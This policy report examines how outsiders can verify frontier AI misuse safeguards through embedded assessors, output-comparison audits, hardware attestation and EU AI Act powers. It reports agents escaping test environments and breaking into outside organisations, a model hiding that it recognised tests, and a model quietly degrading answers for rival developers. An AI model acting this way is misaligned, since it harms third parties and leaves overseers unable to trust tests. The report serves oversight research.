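In 2026, developers began to let assessors work in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

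Embedding assessors at a developer is attractive mainly because they could notice undisclosed changes to misuse safeguards. Someone who is in the building all year might hear staff discuss a change to thresholds or exemptions. Embedded assessors can also follow up a surprising finding at once, and sensitive material can stay on the premises.

The first two attempts were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material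 to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously. Assessors would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The paper focuses on how developers use AI internally and covers other uses of embedded assessment only briefly.

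Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors organise their work around trying to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims. This would suit misuse safeguards well, provided the developer had made a claim precise enough to test.

In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a much larger arrangement, in which Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would red-team models, assess whether they behave as intended, and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that SecureBio was also working as an evaluator.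 The team has six members, who use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the resources that its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

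Little of this work concerns customers who misuse a model. OpenAI's first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, and METR's published work at Anthropic has mostly dealt with similar questions. The Accenture agreement expressly covers safeguards, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks, but a regulator cannot assume that any embedded assessor has checked the classifiers.

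Models may also behave more cautiously than usual with assessors who work like employees. Krywko reports an August experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI labs. If that also applies to dangerous requests, an assessor who tests safeguards from a company account could overestimate how well they work.

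### Protecting what assessors see

Anthropic presents giving a few evaluators deep access as an alternative to publishing details that are commercially sensitive or would help attackers. But the risk of a leak grows with each person who can see a safeguard's design or a working jailbreak.

Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

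Developers can also control the setting of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest issuing company devices, having assessors work on the premises, and dividing an audit so that no single assessor sees everything. These measures suit red-teaming because a skilled red-teamer can still explore the system and change plans.

A more technical solution hides each side's secrets from the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs. Both sides approved the code beforehand and used hardware attestation to confirm that it was running. AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model weights then entered a sealed computing environment, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. Google never saw the prompts, so it could not train the model to pass, and AVERI never saw the weights.

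The method solves the confidentiality problem for a prepared set of prompts, but it doesn't give assessors the design documents, staff interviews or logs they need to check most of the claims in the earlier table. The public also learned little about Gemini, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score.

Common rules for secure access are still at an early stage. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a discussion held by RUSI, a London defence and security think tank that has a Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce. Participants thought it was too early for a definitive regulatory model and prioritised a shared framework to balance evaluation needs against security. They also wanted shared definitions, which the field still lacks.

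### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The legal scholar Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. The answer depends largely on funding, who selects the assessors, and what they may publish.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions for embedded evaluation in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Developers must not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.

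Anthropic pays Accenture, but says this is not ideal and that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and whether it meets the Forum's conditions depends on how much of that business involves Anthropic. METR, by contrast, relies on donations, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it assesses. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so losing one developer's goodwill would not bankrupt it, but METR could lose its access.

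Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members belong to one network, with overlapping boards, former industry staff, and money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many donors worry about extinction from AI. His example is a METR board member and former chief operating officer who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. These ties are a good reason to doubt that four such organisations would provide independent opinions. They are weaker evidence that the organisations favour developers, since METR has publicly rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning, and donors who fear AI have little reason to want flattering reports.

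Government bodies need developers' consent for access, though they don't depend on their money. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which leads Tech Policy Press to question its independence. A tester that needs a developer's permission for future access may hesitate to embarrass that developer, and only compulsory access would remove that pressure.

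The developer also chooses the assessor in all these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The Forum wants each company to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Even a well-chosen assessor may become more lenient over time. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This is hard to avoid because the conversations with staff that make embedded work valuable also lead assessors to befriend the people they are judging.

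METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic may redact confidential material. In a March 2026 review, METR listed five redactions and judged that disclosing the material would have had some downside for Anthropic and would have done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk.

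The redactions in November were far more extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know that they can't see most of the reasons for those conclusions, which they wouldn't have learned from an unmarked omission. But they have to trust METR's judgement on the central point, much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

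Anthropic has said it will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. For misuse safeguards, a rule could let the developer redact attack methods but never the number of successful attacks or the time they took.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction could matter a great deal for safeguards, because an employee's remark may be the only evidence that a team skipped a review or quietly raised a threshold.

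There may also be too few qualified assessors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. For misuse safeguards, that would mean people who can build classifiers, people who can break them, and specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security who can recognise a dangerous answer. AI companies want to hire many of these people too.

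## Whether the deployed system matches the tested one

A test result, however good the assessor, describes the system that the assessor tested, and customers may be using a different one. For the purposes of a robustness claim, the two systems match if four things are the same:

1. **The model:** the same weights, standing instructions and sampling settings.
2. **The safeguards and their settings:** the same classifiers, thresholds and rules, and the same fallback model for blocked requests.
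3. **The product surface:** the same app, programming interface or cloud platform, with the same tools attached.
4. **Enforcement:** the same monitoring, rate limits and bans, with the same people exempt from them.

A match also has a date, because any of the four can change overnight.

Few tests meet this definition in full. An imperfect match can still support a conclusion if it is clear how the difference would affect the result. If specialists fail against a system with account bans switched off, they would presumably also fail against the stricter public product. The effect of other differences is harder to predict. According to SC Media, the testing firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards, and failed. Fable 5 is a more capable model with its own refusal training, so it might have been easier or harder to misuse behind the same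 classifiers. Another partner tested the final launch version, so that result applies directly to the product as it stood on launch day.

### How mismatches arise

Some mismatches arise before release because developers keep adjusting a model while outsiders test it. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that its own evaluations come from the final version unless it specifies otherwise, but that external evaluators test "different iterations of the model", with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Readers therefore have to check which version each outside result describes.

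Companies that deliver a model to customers can also introduce mismatches. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined dozens of services that sell access to two openly available models. It set ten apart because they ran heavily compressed copies, documented adding their own instructions, or ignored the customer's setting for how randomly the model picks words. These practices aren't necessarily dishonest, but a safety test on the model developer's own platform would not cover those ten services. The same question arises for closed models sold through cloud companies, so a careful claim would specify whether the same classifiers apply to every seller's customers.

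Trusted access deliberately creates mismatches between tested and deployed systems, since vetted users of Mythos 5.1 get the same weights as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic also offers every customer on its Enterprise plan indirect access to Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. The product presumably limits what those customers can do with the model, but testing Fable 5.1 doesn't show how well those limits work.

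Two customers can get different models under the same name, as happened when Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people building rival models. Anthropic planned to rewrite the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or adjust a small part of its weights, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor who sent 200 typical requests would have had about a 6% chance of receiving at least one altered answer. Two days after launch, Anthropic recorded in the system card's changelog that it had replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

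A deployed system can also differ from the tested one because of faults. The UK institute found configuration errors in OpenAI's product, and Anthropic's contractors worked for eleven months without biological classifiers. The Next Web describes a second failure on the same contractor platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key. For roughly two weeks, they could access models including Mythos Preview, which ran with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. It has since acknowledged that its February Risk Report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk.

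Mowshowitz concluded from the contractor episode that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there was a good chance they had reached the model by a route where the classifiers weren't running, without needing a jailbreak. Red-teamers normally attack a classifier that is running, so they can work for months without discovering such a route. An assessor therefore needs a complete list of the ways to reach the model before asking how strong the safeguards are.

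### The August change to Fable 5's biology classifier

The retrained biology classifier that Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 is a good case for examining how a change affects earlier evidence, because Anthropic explained how it made the change. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from permitted content, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses. It consulted internal and external experts, created new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier on that data. Fable 5 still sent requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

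The earlier test results for the model without safeguards still applied, since Anthropic announced no change to the model itself. The results for the cyber classifiers were also unaffected, although the company had already added a new cyber classifier before it put Fable 5 back online.

FAR.AI's July results on biology no longer apply to the deployed system. FAR.AI had found that Fable 5's interface rejected every harmful request in its test set when no jailbreak was applied, and that no combination of known techniques amounted to a universal jailbreak. Both findings concerned the old classifier, which blocked almost all biology. The new one may resist the same attacks just as well, but someone would have to run them again to find out.

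The old and new classifiers may each block some attacks that the other misses. An attack tested in July might therefore have a different result in August, whether it originally succeeded or failed. Jailbreaks that worked in July would be certain to still work only if the new classifier blocked nothing that the old one allowed, and retraining seldom changes a classifier in only one direction.

One specific reason to test again is that attackers could disguise dangerous requests as any of the benign uses the rules now permit. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. When the classifier blocked nearly all biology, an attacker gained little by passing off one kind of biology as another. However, the extra detail in the new rules may help the classifier recognise a dangerous request in an innocent setting.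 The safeguards may be no weaker than before, but the July results apply to the earlier version and would not carry over even if the change improved the safeguards in every respect.

The reported 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks does not show whether the changed classifier still catches dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier triggered 1,000 times a day, and 20 of those requests came from people who wanted help with a weapon. After the change, it triggers 150 times a day. Those 150 could include all 20 dangerous requests or none of them, since the drop is 85% in both cases.

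Anthropic's only published statement about retesting was its general assurance that the new classifier still worked on dangerous requests. The company gave no miss rate or results from new jailbreak attempts, and did not mention the dedicated bug bounty that it says it generally runs before a significant change. It may well have done this work. The September card says Fable 5.1 had "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5", which could mean the June version or the August one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, which suggests the August version. The card's sections on safeguard robustness are in its chapter on cyber risks.

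The cyber safeguards had also changed. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Anyone applying the June cyber results to the September product would have to work through the same questions again.

To judge the August change, an assessor would need both versions of the classifier and the dates on which each product switched over. They could then run the same harmful and dual-use requests through both versions and compare the decisions on each request. If the old classifier blocked 950 of 1,000 such requests and the new one blocks 945, the net loss is only five, but the new one might have started blocking 20 requests and stopped blocking 25 others, any of which an attacker could use.

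Next, the assessor would replay the attacks that had failed against the old version, focusing on those that now score just above the threshold. Finally, specialists who had read the rewritten rules would need time to find new ways to disguise harmful requests, since the earlier attacks were designed to beat the old rules. The results would probably fit on one page, and Anthropic could publish the counts without revealing the methods.

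### Five ways to check for a match

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on announcements can use five kinds of check, which differ greatly in what they cover.

| Check | Cost | What a pass proves | Classifiers | Monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change log | Mostly staff time | The developer has not quietly rewritten its record | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed |
| Repeated probe questions | A few dollars a run, plus someone to read the results | The product still treats those questions the same way | Yes | No |
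| Statistical comparison of outputs | Under a dollar and some minutes of computing, once the auditor has a trusted reference | The answers probably come from the claimed model | No | No |
| Hardware attestation | Substantial engineering and a somewhat slower service | A server loaded the approved software | Yes, if inside the approved package | Automated monitoring only |
| Cryptographic proof | Far more computing than the answer itself | The claimed model produced this answer | In principle | No |

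Each entry in a signed change log starts with a version identifier that nobody can reuse for a different version. To create it, the developer runs every file that affects the safeguards through a hash function, which produces a short string that changes if even one character of the file does. The developer adds the date and the hash of the previous entry, signs the result, and gives a copy to an outsider. Because each entry includes the hash of the one before it, the developer can't later remove or alter an entry without causing a mismatch between the hashes.

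An assessor who tests the system puts the identifier in the report, and anyone can later check whether it is still current. Customers would learn that a threshold had changed without learning its value, so the method avoids much of the conflict between openness and security. The developer has to add random text to the file before hashing it, or an attacker could find the threshold by hashing every likely number. The method's weakness is that the log shows what the developer believes it is running. If Anthropic's staff had kept such a log by hand in 2025, it would probably have listed the biological classifiers as active on the contractor platforms. Errors would be less likely if the servers generated the log automatically.

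An assessor can test the product directly by sending the same few hundred probe questions every week from ordinary accounts, including many that lie close to the boundary between permitted and blocked. If the classifier blocks 120 of them one week and 30 the next, something has changed. A set of everyday biology questions would have revealed the August change to Fable 5 within a week, even without an announcement, but not the reason for it or whether dangerous requests were also getting through. The assessor has to keep the questions private and regularly replace some of them, because a developer that recognised them could make sure they always got the expected response.

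### Comparing a service's answers with a model's

Statisticians have worked mostly on a different problem, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin published a method for detecting this, called Model Equality Testing. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and calculates whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. When the three researchers tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

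A dishonest provider that recognises an audit can route the auditor's queries to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that avoids query patterns which would reveal the audit. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service, generates perhaps 100 from a trusted copy of the model, and ranks them all by a score. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. If its answers to many prompts cluster at one end of the ranking, the auditor can conclude that the service runs a different model.

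Providers can also swap in the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, and honest providers differ from each other in ways that look like cheating. *API-TAIL* tackles both problems by scoring each answer for how surprising it is:

*z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation*

An answer is surprising if the claimed model would have been unlikely to choose those words. If the expected total surprise for an answer is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and the observed total is 57, then the answer's score, *z*, is (57 − 40) / 5 = 3.4. If an honest provider lets the model choose words more randomly, all the scores rise together. The auditor therefore finds the randomness setting that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

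To decide how many such outliers are too many, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes a limit that honest services would exceed no more than 5% of the time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the limit for 200 answers is three. A provider replaces 10% of the answers, or about 20, and a quarter of the substitute's answers score above 3. The auditor should then expect about five outliers, and has roughly a 74% chance of seeing at least four and catching the provider. If the provider replaces only 5% of answers, the chance falls to about 24%. (Both figures ignore the occasional honest outlier.)

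The real results were somewhat better than this. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged any honest service at most 6.9% of the time. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. With the same budget and the same allowance for honest variation, adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected nothing.

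But the new method also failed in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The audit never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This matters for safeguards because an older release may write very similar text yet be much easier to jailbreak.

All three tests need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *KBF* (2026) avoids this need by comparing a reseller's service with the developer's official one, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. Its method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about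 17%. The method also can't detect whether the official service itself has changed. For that, an assessor would have to save a large set of its answers at the time of the safeguard test and compare later answers with those.

A greater limitation for this purpose is that these methods identify models, while most of the safeguards are outside the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and should give the same kind of answers to ordinary requests that trigger no classifier. Even a flawless comparison of those answers would therefore show no difference between the two products, although one is heavily guarded and the other lightly. It would also have shown no change in Fable 5 on 7 August.

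### Attestation and cryptographic proof

Attestation checks the software a server has loaded rather than the answers it gives. The developer puts the model, classifiers and settings into one software package, and an assessor tests that package and records its hash. When a server starts, a protected part of its processor measures what the server has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that only genuine chips have. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the recorded hash, and sends the request only if the two match. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for Apple's own AI features, works roughly this way. iPhones refuse to send data to a server whose software is not in a public log.

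Google and the auditing institute AVERI used attestation to confirm which code was running in a single evaluation of Gemini. Covering every server behind a popular chatbot would be a much larger job. Researchers at Phala Network measured the slowdown in 2024 at under 7% for typical language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 chips, which seems tolerable. Approving updates is probably the greater burden. Each new version of a classifier has a new hash, and customers' software would reject it until someone approved it, even if the update was an urgent fix.

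Unlike a statistical comparison of outputs, attestation can cover classifiers, but it proves only that a server loaded certain code. People still have to read the code to learn what it does. For example, if the approved package had contained an instruction to skip the biological classifiers whenever Anthropic's internal-use flag was set, every server on the contractor platforms would have passed attestation while skipping them. Attestation also doesn't cover human investigators or decisions about bans, which are outside the package.

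The hardware is another weak point because the developer or its cloud partner physically controls the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000 intercepts traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to recover signing keys from fully updated machines, and anyone with such keys can forge an attestation. Attestation is very useful to a regulator who trusts the developer not to tamper with its own servers, but a regulator who suspects deliberate deception would also want the hardware inspected.

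A developer can use a cryptographic proof to show which model produced an answer, without anyone having to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's request. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a false one is practically impossible to construct.

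Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang showed with zkLLM that they could produce a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, while the model needs only a fraction of a second to run. The biggest commercial models are far larger. A developer could save money by proving only a random sample of answers, which the auditor would choose after the developer had sent them.

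In principle, the same mathematics could prove that a classifier ran on a request and scored it below the threshold. Proving this for a small classifier that processes only text would take relatively little computation. But the first stage of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards is a probe that uses the model's internal activity as input, so proving the probe's result would also require proving much of the main model's computation. And a proof about one answer is not evidence that the developer sends all its other traffic through the same system.

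### Systems that behave differently under test

All these checks assume that a system which has not changed will behave the same way in use as it did in testing. The best-known counterexample is Volkswagen, which the US Environmental Protection Agency accused in September 2015 of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from data such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had run. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

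Volkswagen's tested cars ran the same code as those in showrooms, so comparing the two would not have revealed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it with a test that did not look like one. They put portable instruments in the boots of diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults for their results.

Language models can recognise tests too. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness (treating a situation as a test) and did not always express this in its written reasoning. The company also found that the model was less aware of being graded in deployment settings than in training. It ran tests in which it suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness, which developers can do because they have the weights. Outsiders can instead use the West Virginia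 approach and send realistic requests from ordinary accounts, as the US Government Accountability Office did when it covertly tested four chatbots.

A model that suspects a test may refuse more often, which would make the safeguards look too strong, or it may conclude that nobody will build the weapon it is asked about and answer more freely, which would make them look too weak. The Transluce experiment, in which models were slightly more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs, weakly supports the first possibility.

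The Volkswagen case differs from AI testing in three ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, while a model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Recognising a test also mainly affects the model's own refusals. A separate classifier that reads only the text of a request should give it the same score either way. Finally, investigators could measure a Volkswagen's emissions in normal driving and compare them with a legal limit. Nobody can check misuse safeguards by watching normal use in the same way, because genuine attempts to build a weapon are rare and look different each time.

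In one respect, cheating would be easier for an AI developer than it was for Volkswagen, whose software had to infer from the steering wheel whether a car was being tested. A developer often knows which accounts belong to its assessors, and could give those accounts stricter thresholds, then loosen them afterwards without a product recall. There is no sign that any developer has done this. Assessors can guard against it with little extra work by repeating part of every test from accounts the developer does not know about.

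### Which changes should trigger a retest

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with explicit conditions for its validity, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They propose periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring to catch changes in an API's behaviour or configuration.

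| Event | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| New model weights | Test all safeguards again before release |
| Classifier retrained or its rules rewritten | Red-team the affected field before release, and run fixed request sets in the others |
| Threshold loosened | Replay earlier attacks, starting with those that nearly succeeded |
| New fallback model | Test what attackers can get from it once a request is blocked |
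| New product, tool or cloud seller | Confirm that every safeguard runs there, then attack it |
| New group of exempt users | Test the looser configuration separately, along with the vetting |
| Emergency repair of a jailbreak | Release the repair at once and test afterwards |
| New jailbreak published for a similar system | Try it, even though nothing in the product has changed |

The fallback model is easy to overlook. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the fallback for biology questions, it changed what an attacker receives even when the classifier works perfectly. Anthropic described Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, which justifies using it as a fallback, but an assessor would also want to know how it compares with Opus 4.8.

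Requiring a full retest after every change would make safeguards worse, because developers would put off small improvements and known jailbreaks would stay open while waiting for testers. This is the reason to let emergency repairs go live before they are retested. They still need testing within days, because a classifier trained to block one attack can become worse at detecting another.

The opposite danger is that the developer decides for itself which changes are significant. A numerical rule would reduce that discretion. For example, the developer could run a fixed set of several thousand requests through each new configuration and commission a retest if more than 2% of the decisions changed, or if even a handful of clearly harmful requests got through. The August update would almost certainly have met the first condition if the set had included everyday biology questions.

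Under such a rule, the developer has to compare each version with the last one that assessors tested. If the developer compared it only with the previous version, ten updates that each changed 1.9% of decisions could together change almost a fifth of them without triggering the rule. The rule would also miss changes that leave every decision unchanged, such as a smaller monitoring team or a more lenient ban policy. Those changes would need their own triggers, and outsiders would have to rely on records and staff to know when such a change had occurred.

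## Legal powers to inspect and audit

A developer can refuse to show its logs to an assessor who works by invitation. The law can require developers to cooperate, though most AI laws so far require only partial cooperation. Some make a developer publish a document. Others let officials question the developer or test its systems. In some industries, inspectors can also enter offices and copy records.

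### Four legal tools

| Legal tool | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | What exactly the developer claims, and whether its account later changes | Whether the claim is true |
| Duty to answer questions | Which tests the developer ran, who is exempt from safeguards, where the thresholds are | Anything the developer does not know or decides to hide |
| Power to test the system | How well the safeguards resist attack in one configuration | What ran last month, or runs on another product |
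| Power to enter, take records and interview staff | Whether the company did what its documents describe | How well the safeguards would resist a new attack |

The gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic would have been hard to find under any of the four. Neither a published report nor an answer to a regulator would have revealed it, because the company did not know about it. A test of the consumer app would have missed it too, because the biological classifiers were running there. Inspectors with access to every system might have noticed that the contractor platforms had no classifier records, but only if they had thought to check those platforms.

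The tools work better in combination. A precise published claim gives officials something to test, and a developer's answers tell them which configurations exist.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, officials can enter the premises of the largest online platforms, copy records and ask staff to explain how the algorithms work. The EU's AI Act includes no such power of inspection in its articles on general-purpose models, so a regulator checking a safeguard claim has to rely on questions and tests.

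### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them, through its AI Office, only from 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information to assess whether a developer is complying. Each request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Officials could therefore ask for every test a developer ran on a classifier, including unpublished tests that readers of a system card have no power to request.

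A developer can be fined for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when it answers a request, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

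The word "incomplete" covers a developer that runs five tests and reports only the best one. An honest mistake can count as negligence. If a company wrongly assured the Commission that its classifiers ran everywhere, the Commission could argue that a careful company would have checked first. That gives developers a reason to look for gaps before they answer.

The AI Office can test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation: to assess compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including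 source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The regulation allows much deeper access than the Act's wording suggests. Depending on what the evaluation needs, the Commission can request model weights, access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can request every level of access that the developer's employees have.

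The Commission can also specify how fast the system must respond and how many requests it must handle. This matters because an automated search for jailbreaks can require several hundred thousand prompts, and an ordinary account's rate limits would stop it early. Developers must not impose any constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

Commission officials can require a developer to switch off logging of their access, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its model to refuse them. But offline monitoring searches logs of past traffic, so an unlogged test cannot show whether that monitoring would have caught an attacker. The Commission would therefore need to repeat part of its test from ordinary accounts, with logging on.

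These rules give access to a "general-purpose AI model", but most misuse safeguards sit outside the model, so a developer might argue that its classifiers are separate software that the rules don't cover. The Commission has a good reply, because Article 92 lets the AI Office discuss "internal safeguards for preventing systemic risks" before it requests access, and a classifier runs on infrastructure that the implementing rules cover. The powers are too new for a court to have settled the point.

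### Corrective measures

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply with a request risks the same fines as one that gives false answers.

Under the wording on risk reduction, stronger safeguards can be requested only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised concern. A worrying document or a newspaper report would not be enough by itself, so testing is more important than it first appears.

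In an emergency, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the available evidence suggests an infringement. The Commission can also take a slower, more cooperative route and accept a developer's promises. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to EU competition law, in which a company can offer remedies that the Commission makes binding without finding that the company broke the law. For example, a developer might promise to retest its classifiers after every retraining, and the Commission could enforce that promise.

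### How the EU has used its powers

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests. The questions covered how developers protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

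The best-known inquiries concern AI agents that escaped from test environments during the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is some evidence that voluntary disclosure may not give regulators enough information, since the office asked for more as soon as it had the power to insist.

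In November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission had not opened formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission can test a model before it opens formal proceedings, but a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

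### Whether the law covers a model still in testing

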